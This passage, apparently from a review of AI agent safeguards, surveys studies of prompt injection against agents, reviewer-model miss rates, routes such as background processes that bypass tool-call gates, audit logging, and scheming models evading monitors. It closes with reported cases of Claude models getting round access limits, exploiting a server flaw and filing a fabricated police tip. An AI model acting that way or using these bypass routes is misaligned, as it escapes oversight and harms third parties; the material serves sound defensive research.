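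The comparison's sponsor makes one of the products, so the details matter. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, so they were not tailored to GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave both agents the same browser tools, without the protections built into each company's own browser extension. OpenAI then released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic notes that this could change them.

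Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weak evidence, because ten runs of one scenario are likely to end the same way. The number of different scenarios is a better guide. Even if all 72 scenarios are independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 4% at the 95% confidence level. Willison asked for more independent confirmation before accepting the result. Both reviewers have failed under attack elsewhere. OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and Willison (2026) reported in late August that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a working attack on auto mode.

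### When the request is vague

Independent tests on ambiguous requests have found far higher miss rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine work on computer systems, such as cancelling old jobs or restarting faulty services. Each request had a definite set of permitted targets among similar ones that the agent should leave alone. Auto mode's reviewer approved 70.3% of the harmful actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

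Ji and colleagues designed the test to be difficult and do not think it contradicts Anthropic's 17% figure. Employees' agents rarely face two nearly identical jobs that belong to different people. But the test uses the kind of request for which a model seems preferable to a rule.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same requests to find out why reviewers fail. It tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Qwen Code. The reviewers approved 54% to 93% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. They refused harmless actions about as often as harmful ones, so there was no clear evidence that they could tell the two apart.

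A more capable reviewer did not help. When Yang and colleagues replaced Codex's reviewer with a stronger OpenAI model, misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. With Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's reviewer, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the model declined to answer every time an action reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when the reviewer gives no answer. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. Trębacz and colleagues had found that stronger models were better at judging both risk and intent, so the benefit of a stronger reviewer seems to depend on whether the session contains enough information to judge.

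For 132 of the 143 harmful actions, the rule that made the action harmful appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files for a range of support tickets without mentioning that some belonged to a colleague. No reviewer could establish for certain that those files were off limits. A cautious one could still refuse the deletion, and under auto mode's instructions a vague request does not authorise whatever the agent selects. But a reviewer that applied this instruction strictly would also block many deletions that the user wanted.

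Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated its limits, such as that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to the user and to a certain component. They sent the same recorded actions to the reviewers again:

| Reviewer | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, limits stated |
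|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell sharply, which a change in strictness alone could not achieve. (Claude Code's miss rate on the original requests differs from the earlier 54% because reviewers do not always decide the same way twice.)

Auto mode hides tool outputs from its reviewer to keep out planted instructions, so when a command cancels a job by number, the reviewer may have no way to find out who owns the job. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues ran ten configurations of a common reviewer. With the limits stated, these missed 60% of the harmful job cancellations when they had no tool outputs and 4% when they had them.

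Codex's reviewer had access to the outputs but sometimes approved actions it had rated as poorly authorised. It rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how much damage the action could do. In one run, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised and medium risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an action outside the limits. A clear request appeared to be the best safeguard in the experiment, but Yang and colleagues took the sentences stating the limits from the answer key. Real users would have to think of the limits themselves, and nobody has tested what happens if they leave one out. The experiment also involved no attackers.

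### Setting a target for misses

A company might prefer to set a maximum miss rate in advance. Many reviewer models can give each action a risk score, and the gate then blocks everything above a threshold. Ray tried this with 23 models and 132 items from AgentDojo, of which 97 were harmless and 35 harmful. The threshold came from a standard statistical method called conformal calibration:

1. Collect the scores of *n* actions known to be harmful.
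2. Multiply *n* + 1 by the target miss rate and round down to get a whole number *k*.
3. Block every action that scores at least as high as the *k*th lowest of the harmful scores. If *k* is 0, block everything.

This keeps the average miss rate at or below the target if future harmful actions resemble the sample. With a target of 5%, all 23 models had to block everything.

This result came from the small sample, not from the quality of the models. Ray used half of the items to set the threshold and the other half to test it, so each half contained only 17 or 18 harmful items. For 18, the calculation gives 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to 0, so even a perfect reviewer would have had to block everything. A sample of 19 harmful items would have been enough to avoid this, and Ray describes the result as an argument for collecting more examples of violations.

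Anthropic's 52 real harmful examples would be enough to set a threshold for a 5% target, but a 1% target would require at least 99. Companies with well-behaved agents collect such examples slowly, which is one reason they rely on artificial ones.

Results at looser targets are more informative about the models. With a target of 10%, Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, missed about 1% of harmful items but blocked 78% of harmless ones. With a target of 20%, it missed about 14%, though the uncertainty range extended to 26%. These numbers should not be applied to auto mode or Auto-review, because Ray's items were short instructions with no tool call or session around them and no indication of whether they came from a user or an attacker. Some of the attackers' goals look harmless without that information.

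Ray also tested two small models as reviewers of a working agent's tool calls. The agent encountered planted instructions 949 times in each condition. Without a reviewer, 4.7% of the attacks succeeded. A reviewer with 3 billion parameters reduced this to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A reviewer with 7 billion parameters blocked only 12% of calls, but 3.2% of attacks still succeeded, and a reduction that small could be due to chance.

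### Models that hide their intent

In nearly all of these tests, the danger came from a misunderstanding or from an outsider. An agent could also pursue a goal of its own and conceal it, which researchers call scheming. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not defend against scheming. A scheming model could make a harmful request look routine, or cause harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not examine its actions. They recommend additional methods, such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

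Anthropic says it does not currently see models pursuing goals of their own. If a model did, Anthropic expects auto mode to help when the model hides its reasoning but proposes an action that breaks a rule. The reviewer never reads the agent's reasoning, so false reasoning cannot mislead it. However, it has no grounds to refuse an action that looks harmless.

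## What agents do after an action is refused

Claude Code and Codex both give the agent a reason when they refuse an action, and the agent then looks for another way to do the task. A system can instead replace the action, as when the shop's gate cancels the $240 refund to the gift card and pays $40 to the original card. Or it can refuse without giving a reason, so the agent has to guess what was wrong.

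Supplying the replacement action prevents an agent under an attacker's influence from choosing what runs, whereas asking for a revision leaves that choice with the agent. Suppose the gate refuses a $240 refund only because it is more than the lamp cost. An agent that still follows the planted note could propose $40 to the same gift card, or six refunds of $40, and the gate has to catch every attempt. If a gate misses 10% of harmful proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is about 27%. The chance is probably lower when the attempts are similar, since a gate that catches one is likely to catch the next.

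Telling an agent why its action was refused can also give away information. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) describes tests in which an AI seller negotiates with a buyer. When a guard rejects the seller's draft, the seller gets feedback and one chance to revise. The feedback leaves out the buyer's price limit, which the seller could otherwise exploit.

### What a reason adds

Sankar and colleagues tested five models with the same gate, with and without an explanation for each refusal. Without an explanation, agents often repeated the refused call. Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct refused actions, or about 1.9 attempts at each. With explanations, it made about 1.4 attempts at each. Across all five models, blocked calls fell from 983 without explanations to 719 with them.

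Agents also recovered more often when a refusal came with an explanation, after 9.1% of refused actions compared with 5.5% without one. For example, they looked up the customer or obtained a confirmation, then made the call again. Both rates are low, but some refused actions have no permitted version, so an explanation could not help. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance.

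Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, found a much larger effect. Their system treats every prompt, tool input and tool output as a database record and tracks which earlier records each new one came from. In their example, a user asks an agent to buy the same shirt again. The agent opens the user's email to get a verification code, and one email contains an instruction to buy a second product. A call to buy that product looks ordinary, but the product number comes from the email instead of the order history. This breaks a rule, so the system blocks the call.

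The agent then receives the rule it broke, the relevant records and the sources it may use. It still chooses its new call, but from a much narrower range, and it must write the call as a database query that shows where each argument comes from. The system checks this call too.

To isolate the effect of the message, Summers and colleagues kept the rules the same and changed only the response to a violation. They used Qwen3 235B as the agent and AgentDyn, a benchmark of prompt injection in shopping, software and everyday tasks. The changes are relative to an agent with no safeguard:

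| Response to a violation | Change in task success | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| End the session | −36.2 points | About 0% |
| Report only that the agent broke a security policy | −10.5 points | About 0% |
| Explain the violation and name permitted sources | +6.5 points | About 0% |

In all three versions, safety came from the rules, and the response to a refused action determined how much useful work the agent completed. The gain from explanations may be large here because every test contains an attack, so a refused agent always has a legitimate task to return to.

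The explanations were also unusually helpful. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote separate rules for each task from the user's request, using examples that the researchers had corrected by hand. One resulting message tells the agent to buy the shirt from the order history, which nearly gives away the answer. A company that writes one set of rules for all its customers could not be as specific. Generated rules can also be too strict. On another benchmark, they lowered Kimi K2.5's task success, which had been almost perfect without them.

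Giving the agent a reason for the refusal can also improve safety when the checker is a fallible model. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a reviewer model called TS-Guard and tested two kinds of feedback against attacks hidden in tool outputs. Without a safeguard, 86.5% of the attacks succeeded. This fell to 26.0% when the agent received only TS-Guard's safety rating, and to 7.0% when it also received the analysis behind the rating. Task success was 52.3% without a safeguard, 52.5% with the rating alone and 58.1% with the analysis added. An agent that understands why a call was dangerous may abandon the attacker's goal instead of trying another way to reach it.

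A revised action still needs to be checked, even when the agent has been told why the first one was refused. *AgentVisor* (2026) gives the agent a detailed record of the failed check, including the broken rule, the conditions a new call must meet and the part of the user's goal that is still allowed. The agent revises its call once and the new call runs immediately, which saves time but relies on the agent to follow the instructions. *Organizational Control Layer* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the seller takes no action in that round after a second rejection.

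### How TRIAD guides a revision

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, present TRIAD, a system designed for tasks that are partly harmful. The shop's customer has a legitimate request, and only the planted note is malicious. A reviewer with a yes-or-no verdict tends to reject the whole task. TRIAD adds a third verdict, "update", which tells the agent to drop the harmful part and keep going:

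1. The agent writes a plan and proposes a tool call.
2. Tri-Guard, a separate language model, reads the task, the session so far, the plan, the proposed call and the list of tools. It writes an analysis and chooses "proceed", "update" or "refuse".
3. After "proceed", the call runs.
4. After "update", the agent reads the analysis and makes a new proposal, which Tri-Guard checks again.
5. After "refuse", the agent writes a refusal to the user, and the session ends without another tool call.

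If Tri-Guard returns "update" three times at the same step, the session ends and the last proposal does not run. Of 1,885 cases that began with "update", 93.4% were settled after one revision and only 2.5% reached this limit.

Tri-Guard needed special training to use the third verdict well. Sun and colleagues collected tasks from existing benchmarks of attacks and harmful requests and had agents carry them out. They labelled ordinary sessions "proceed", sessions hijacked by an injected instruction "update", and sessions in which the user asked for something harmful "refuse". GPT-5.4 then wrote an analysis of each session, covering the user's intent, the agent's reasoning and the safety of the current action. Sun and colleagues discarded any analysis whose verdict differed from the label. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on the results, using 5,288 sessions in all.

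TRIAD was tested on Agent Security Bench, which pairs 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacker instructions. Some attacks arrived in tool outputs. Others arrived in the user's own message, which is a stress test because attackers can rarely edit what a user types. TRIAD reduced average attack success from 74.45% to 10.42% and raised average task success from 28.45% to 68.60% across four agents and both kinds of attack.

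The rise in task success needs some care. Every test contained an attack, and an agent that follows an attacker often neglects the user. TRIAD was therefore mostly restoring work that the attacks had disrupted, and the result does not measure what it costs in ordinary sessions. The gain also varied widely between agents. For attacks in tool outputs, these were the results for the weakest and strongest of the four:

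| Agent | Attack success, unguarded | Attack success, TRIAD | Task success, unguarded | Task success, TRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.5% | 6.1% | 1.6% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.4% | 11.4% | 70.4% | 72.8% |

An agent that already resists almost every injection, as the Claude models did in Trajectory Labs' comparison, would have still less to gain.

The loop alone is not enough to preserve task success. When Sun and colleagues replaced Tri-Guard with the untrained Qwen3.5-9B, attack success was even lower, at about 5.5%, but task success was only 26.4%, slightly below the unguarded agents' rate. The untrained model usually refused the whole task when it noticed an attack. Training therefore raised task success by 42 points but also raised attack success by about 5 points. A shop might accept that tradeoff for $40 refunds but not for large bank transfers.

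### Two accounts of ToolSafe

ToolSafe also checks each call before it runs and gives the agent feedback. In Sun and colleagues' tests, it blocked slightly more attacks than TRIAD but preserved very few tasks. They report results for ToolSafe with three of the four agents, which average as follows over both kinds of attack:

| | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 82.7% | 20.1% |
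| ToolSafe | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| TRIAD | 9.1% | 67.3% |

Mou and colleagues' own results for ToolSafe are much better. On the same benchmark, with attacks in tool outputs, the two agents they tested completed 49.0% and 58.1% of tasks, slightly more than without a safeguard. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed 42.8% of tasks with ToolSafe's feedback and 26.9% without a safeguard. It completed only 20.8% when a safeguard using the same reviewer ended the session at the first sign of an attack.

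Each team found that its own system worked best, but they used different agents, and Sun and colleagues changed some of the benchmark's settings. Sun and colleagues also describe ToolSafe's feedback as a generic hint to try safer tools, whereas Mou and colleagues got their best results by passing on the full analysis. The type of feedback probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because when Sun and colleagues put TS-Guard into TRIAD's own loop with Qwen3-32B, the agent refused to answer in about 90% of sessions and completed almost no tasks. TS-Guard's judgements were apparently too strict for these tests. An independent comparison would be more convincing than either team's result.

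### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict all this. A safeguard intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly.

They used the airline and retail tasks from τ-bench and two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The simplest agent made its tool calls directly. In a second design, the same model played three roles: it planned the next step, proposed an action and then checked the proposal as a "verifier". A third design added the company's rules to the verifier's prompt. (Sah and colleagues call the last two designs Triad and Triad-Safety, but they have no connection with Sun and colleagues' TRIAD.)

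After a refusal, the agent received a reason and could try again. If the verifier rejected three proposals in one turn, the third ran anyway so that the session could continue. In a product, this rule would let an agent get past the check by persisting. The rule hardly affected the experiment, because agents reached the limit in only 28 sessions, and only one of those ended in success.

Sah and colleagues counted a task as a safe success if the agent reached the goal without breaking a rule at any point. These are the results for the simplest agent and for the one whose verifier had the rules:

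| | Airline, no verifier | Airline, verifier | Retail, no verifier | Retail, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, all successes | 22.7% | 23.3% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, safe successes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, all successes | 28.7% | 25.3% | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, safe successes | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one did not lower it in any of the four settings. The "tax" that Sah and colleagues measured is mainly extra computation. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

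The most common violation was inventing a customer's details. In one retail session with no verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal information. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. The agent then completed the task without ever establishing who the customer was.

This kind of verifier was unlikely to stop that. Its instructions told it to approve any tool that searches for a customer, because agents need such tools to identify people. This also makes the 94% figure hard to interpret. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, where 93.7% of sessions contained an invented identifier or similar fabrication. The verifier was missing this violation, which mattered most, even if it intercepted others. Sah and colleagues recommend a simple programmed check that every identifier in a call appeared earlier in the session's records.

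They also conclude that agents recover poorly from refusals, with success rates of about 21% at best after an intervention. But these agents rarely succeeded under any circumstances. In the two designs with a verifier, 18.7% of sessions with a refusal and no tool error succeeded, compared with 21.3% of sessions with neither, so the refusals may have done little harm.

### Why other safeguards raised task success

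Agent-C raised the share of tasks completed within the rules on the same benchmark, and TRIAD and Environment Steering raised task success on others. The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | What checks the action | What the agent gets after a refusal | Agents | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | The agent's own model | A reason | 9 and 20 billion parameters | Goal reached with no violation, including invented identifiers |
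| Kamath and colleagues (Agent-C) | A solver that applies written rules and looks up facts | Another attempt, then an error message | From 8 billion parameters to Claude and GPT-5 | Goal reached with every tool call within the written rules |
| Sun and colleagues | A model trained for the purpose | A detailed analysis | From Qwen3-32B to GPT-5.1 | User's task completed despite an attack |
| Summers and colleagues | Rules about where data came from, with some judgements by a model | The broken rule and permitted sources | Five large open-weight models | User's task completed despite an attack |

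Feedback alone cannot explain the difference, because Sah and colleagues' agents were also told why their actions were refused. Model size cannot explain it either, because with Agent-C, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B completed 42% of the retail tasks within the rules.

The difference between the checkers is a more likely cause. Agent-C's solver can look up whether an order belongs to the customer, while Sah and colleagues' verifier was the same small model that had just proposed the action. A model that invents a postcode may also fail to detect the error when it checks its own proposal.

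The studies also measure safety differently. Sah and colleagues' standard is stricter than Agent-C's, since one invented identifier makes a whole session unsafe. Agent-C's rules check that a look-up found a customer, so a made-up name that matched a real account would satisfy them. In the tests of TRIAD and Environment Steering, attacks had already disrupted the unguarded agents' work, which left more room for a safeguard to improve it. A fair test would run several checkers with the same agents on the same tasks and score them by one definition of a violation.

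### How certain the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues treat the verifier tax as the most consequential finding in their systematic review. They argue that agents look for other unsafe routes once a gate blocks the direct one. The original experiment gives little support for this. The agent that invented "John Doe" had no verifier, so no gate had blocked anything. They also describe the finding as showing that enforcement reduces safe task completion, but the measured rates do not show this.

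The review makes clear that the evidence is weak. It rates nine main claims with GRADE, a method from medicine for judging how much further research is likely to change a result. Seven claims receive the lowest rating, "very low", which means that further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. Two receive "moderate" and none receives "high".

Each claim started at "high" and lost one level for each of these problems it had: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, tests too far removed from real use, and too little data. The verifier tax lost three levels and ended at "very low", partly because it rests on a single study. The claim that runtime rules achieve 100% conformance in narrow domains also ended at "very low", so the contrast between the two is uncertain. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low", and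 that stricter readers should lower every rating by one level.

The main search ended in May 2026, before the publication of TRIAD and Environment Steering. The ratings therefore do not cover either system.

### Attacks that occur only with a gate

In Ray's tests of small reviewer models on a working agent, the gate also changed the agent's later behaviour. Across 949 AgentDojo cases, the gate with the 3-billion-parameter reviewer cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls and the agent completed fewer tasks.

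Much of that loss in task success brought no protection. In 560 of the cases, which involved office work such as email and calendars, no attack succeeded even without the gate. The gate still blocked 85% of the calls in those cases, and task success fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Ray then repeated the 389 cases from the other three areas and compared the outcomes case by case:

| Reviewer | Attack succeeded only without the gate | Attack succeeded only with the gate |
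|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 34 | 5 |
| 7 billion parameters | 29 | 22 |

According to Ray, blocking one action sometimes led the agent to take a different course of action, in which another attack succeeded. The larger reviewer blocked far fewer calls and appeared to create almost as many attacks as it prevented. Some of these cases may be random variation, because the number of successful attacks without a gate changed from 45 to 38 when Ray reran the same 389 cases. Running each case several times would show how many of the extra attacks the gate caused.

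Ray also proves that recordings of an agent working without a gate cannot, in general, show how well the agent will work with one. Two agents can have identical recorded sessions, and a reviewer can be equally accurate on both, yet when the gate blocks the first harmful action, one agent may stop while the other tries a new harmful action, which the gate must also catch. The recordings cannot show this difference because they contain no blocked actions.

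Ray uses a worked example to show why a gate should keep a record of its earlier refusals. An agent whose first proposal is blocked makes a second. Second proposals all get the same low risk score, but they are harmful 60% of the time if the first proposal's score was high and only 2% of the time if it was low. A gate that uses only the current score has to treat these cases alike. If the total risk must stay at or below 5%, the best gate with a memory blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per session, compared with 1.14 for the best gate with a single fixed threshold. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning would apply to any agent whose behaviour after a refusal depends on what it was trying to do before.

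This limits what many tests of reviewer models can show. For example, Anthropic's 17% miss rate for auto mode comes from recorded actions. It estimates how often the reviewer would let such an action through, not how often harm would occur in sessions with an active reviewer. Harm could be more common than the miss rate suggests if refused agents find other harmful routes, or less common if a single refusal usually makes them change course. In OpenAI's snapshot of Auto-review, Codex continued more safely after four of seven refusals, but seven refusals are too few to show which effect is larger.

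Trajectory Labs' comparison avoids this problem because it ran the agents with their reviewers switched on. Ray recommends such paired runs for any gate whose refusals the agent can see, and recommends reporting task success and the share of blocked calls alongside the number of successful attacks.

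## Which actions are checked and what is recorded

A gate's miss rate describes only the actions that reach the gate. The robot's guarantee also required every action to pass through the check, which was easy to arrange for a machine with one motor. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation. An agent's software can usually cause effects by several routes, so even a perfect gate on one of them can leave harmful actions unchecked.

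The shop's support agent comes close to complete mediation because it has only three tools, and the harness runs them all. Complete mediation is much harder for a coding agent, which can run commands. If a gate approves a command that starts a program, the program may then change files or open network connections, and it may keep running after the command has finished. A gate on tool calls doesn't check any of this because none of it involves a new tool call.

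### Gateway, harness or operating system

Developers can put a check in three main places. The first is a gateway, a separate program between the harness and the servers that provide its tools. The second is inside the harness itself, as with Claude Code's hooks. The third is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs have to go through to open a file or a network connection.

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, compared these places systematically. They listed 15 routes from a model's decision to an effect and eight placements, including one with no check at all. For each combination, they worked out whether the check would cover the route:

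| Placement of the check | Routes checked | Blocked by other means | Depends on the set-up | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for tools reached over the network | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tools also routed through the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
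| Permission system plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five routes bypass safeguards placed anywhere outside the kernel. They include background programs that outlive the call that started them and jobs the agent schedules to run later. Adding a gateway to a harness's permission system gives more information about some actions but covers none of these routes.

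The kernel has by far the widest coverage, but a check there has the least information. For the shop's refund, a gateway would receive the name of the tool, the amount and the gift card. A check in the harness could also use the rest of the session. A check in the kernel would receive only the fact that a particular process had opened a connection to a particular address, which isn't enough to determine whether the customer was owed $40 or $240. It would also have to process activity from programs unrelated to the agent.

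Checks in the kernel miss only one route, a tool that runs inside the harness and changes only the harness's memory. A check in the harness covers that route, so Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining the two. Few products work in the kernel so far. Gateways, which have the narrowest coverage, were the largest group among the systems that Toyoda and colleagues classified.

Developers can also approach complete mediation by closing routes, since a route that nobody can use doesn't need a check. For example, they can block direct network connections or give a support agent no command line. Auto-review similarly leaves actions inside the sandbox unchecked and examines only requests to go beyond it, so its protection depends on how well the sandbox confines the agent.

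### What guardscope measured

The table comes from analysis. To test it, Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope, a program that replays a fixed set of 15 actions through a real harness. Seven of the actions are tool calls. The other eight write files, start processes, open network connections or read credentials without going through a tool call. A sensor in the kernel independently records what happens. guardscope then compares the sensor's record with the safeguard's own and puts each action into one of three classes:

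- A checked action reached the safeguard, which allowed or denied it.
- A bypassed action took effect without reaching the safeguard.
- A prevented action was stopped by something other than the safeguard's policy, such as a block on network connections.

A safeguard may not be working yet even after it has started. Before each run, guardscope therefore attempts an action that the policy forbids, and continues only if the safeguard blocks it. When a denial is recorded, guardscope also checks the kernel for evidence that the action did not happen.

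The harness placements checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. The simplest gateway checked only the tool calls that went over the network. Blocking direct connections prevented two more actions.

ActPlane, the kernel-level product in the test, did worse than the analysis might suggest. It checked seven actions and missed eight: all seven tool calls and one network action. A kernel check covers an operation only if the check's developers have attached a hook to that operation, and ActPlane had no suitable hooks for these eight. Its programs also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

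The harness and ActPlane each checked about half of the 15 actions on the list, with little overlap. Combined, they would have checked 14, but nobody ran them together.

These results were the same in every run and the kernel sensor confirmed them, so they are good evidence that a gate on tool calls can miss other actions completely. They are much weaker evidence about the full table, since the 15 actions used only 4 of the 15 routes. Toyoda and colleagues also drew up the list of routes with the help of two AI models, and it may be incomplete. Because guardscope replays fixed actions without a language model, it cannot show how often agents use the unchecked routes in practice. "Checked" also does not mean that the safeguard made the right decision.

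### What a record must contain

When an unchecked or wrongly approved action causes harm, people have to use records to work out what happened. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads customer records and emails somebody outside the company. The next day, the recipient reports that the email contained information it should not have. The company needs to know what the agent did, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible.

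A log that says only "email sent" answers none of these questions. For the shop's refund, a useful record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action and arguments | Refund $240 for this order to a gift card |
| Source of the arguments | Amount and card from a delivery note that outsiders can edit |
| Decision and reason | Blocked, because the card did not pay for the order |
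| Result | No payment |
| What happened next | Agent proposed $40 to the original card, gate allowed it, payment succeeded |
| Chain of responsibility | Customer, support agent, refund tool, payment service; no staff approval |
| Time | From a clock that the agent cannot change |

Leaving out one of these can make a rule impossible to check. For example, if refunds above $100 need a manager's approval but the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether a $240 refund followed the rule. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant record, compliance with that rule is undecidable.

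Shah and Kathrotia describe an experiment that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the checker couldn't apply rules about what must happen before an action and could only flag types of action that are generally risky. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording each approval's identifier and how many times the agent has used it, so that an auditor can tell whether one approval covered two payments.

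The record also has to include actions that did not run. In Nian and colleagues' example, a policy check blocks the agent's first email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether it was an ordinary message or a second attempt to get around the rule. If a log shows no blocked attempt, either there was none or nobody recorded it. Markers at the start and end of each phase might help auditors tell which, but Nian and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

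Responsibility is harder to record when agents delegate work. Suppose one agent asks a second to handle a refund, and the second uses a tool from another company. A log may record that the second agent called the tool, but not who gave it the task or why it chose that tool. The full chain of responsibility runs from the user through each agent and tool to the outside service, and includes anyone who approved the action.

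The harness has to supply the information about where text came from itself, because an attacker can forge any such information copied from the text. In the replay experiment, one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each tool result to the call that produced it solved this problem.

Records this detailed contain customers' names, messages and payment details, so they create a privacy risk. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as keyed hashes (fingerprints that only someone with a secret key can compute) and keeping full texts in an encrypted or access-controlled store.

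### Signed and chained records

Auditors also need to know whether anyone has changed the records since the harness wrote them. In a chained log, each entry has a hash that depends on its own contents and on the previous entry's hash:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

The function H computes the hash. Changing even one character of the text almost certainly changes the hash, and finding another text with the same hash is not feasible in practice.

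Suppose the shop's log has three entries: an order look-up, a $240 refund and an email. If somebody later changes the refund to $40, the second entry no longer matches its hash. They could calculate a new hash for it, but then the third entry would no longer match. Deleting the refund breaks the chain in the same way.

Someone who can rewrite the whole log could also recalculate every later hash. A digital signature makes this harder because producing a valid one requires a private key. It also lets an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that wrote it. Nian and colleagues therefore rank signed records above chained records, followed by logs that only accept new entries and then unprotected logs.

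Signatures offer little protection against an operator who holds the key and can rewrite the store. Shah and Kathrotia state that their design does not cover this case. Removing entries from the end of a log is hard to notice because the shorter chain is still valid, but a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere would reveal the removal.

None of this helps with an action that was never logged. If a refund bypasses the harness, the log contains only a look-up followed by an email, and every hash and signature is still correct. Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged side channels as an open problem, along with attackers who flood the log with events.

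Finding an omission requires a second, independent record. The shop could compare its log with the payment provider's statement, much as guardscope compares a safeguard's records with the kernel's. This works for payments because the provider keeps its own records, but for many actions no second record exists.

An agent's text can sometimes preserve a little evidence when the logs are gone. Nian and colleagues describe implicit execution tracing, which slightly changes a model's word choices so that an auditor with the right key can tell which agent wrote which passage. It attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in groups of four to six agents. In a test that removed all the agents' identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24%. The method cannot show whether an action followed a rule, and it cannot repair altered records.

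### The cost of checking and recording

Aegis is a gate that produces signed and chained records for every tool call it receives. It extracts the text from the call's arguments, scans it for signs of danger and applies the developer's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. *Auditable Agents* reports these measurements:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks blocked before taking effect | 48 of 48 |
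| False-block rate on 500 harmless calls | 1.2% |
| Median added delay | 8.3 milliseconds |
| Delay that 99% of calls did not exceed | 23.1 milliseconds |

The delay is negligible for most agents, since a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The checks would add about a quarter of a second to a session with 30 tool calls. But Aegis does not consult a reviewer model for these checks, and the measurement does not include the time a person takes to decide on a held call.

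The attack result is weaker evidence because researchers selected the 48 cases. Even if these were a random sample of the attacks that Aegis would face, its miss rate could be as high as 6% at the 95% confidence level. The harmless calls were mostly simple, such as reading a file or querying a database, and a shop's real traffic could produce more false blocks. Aegis also sits between the model's tool call and the software that runs it, so it neither checks nor logs actions that take another route. Its records identify the agent that made a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

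### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In 2026, Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages. The use of link-shortening services shows a failure of complete mediation, since the tool's limits did not cover every way of reaching a page. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal.

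In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it came to a Philadelphia police page with a form for tips about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. It had made this up, and the page did not contain a description.

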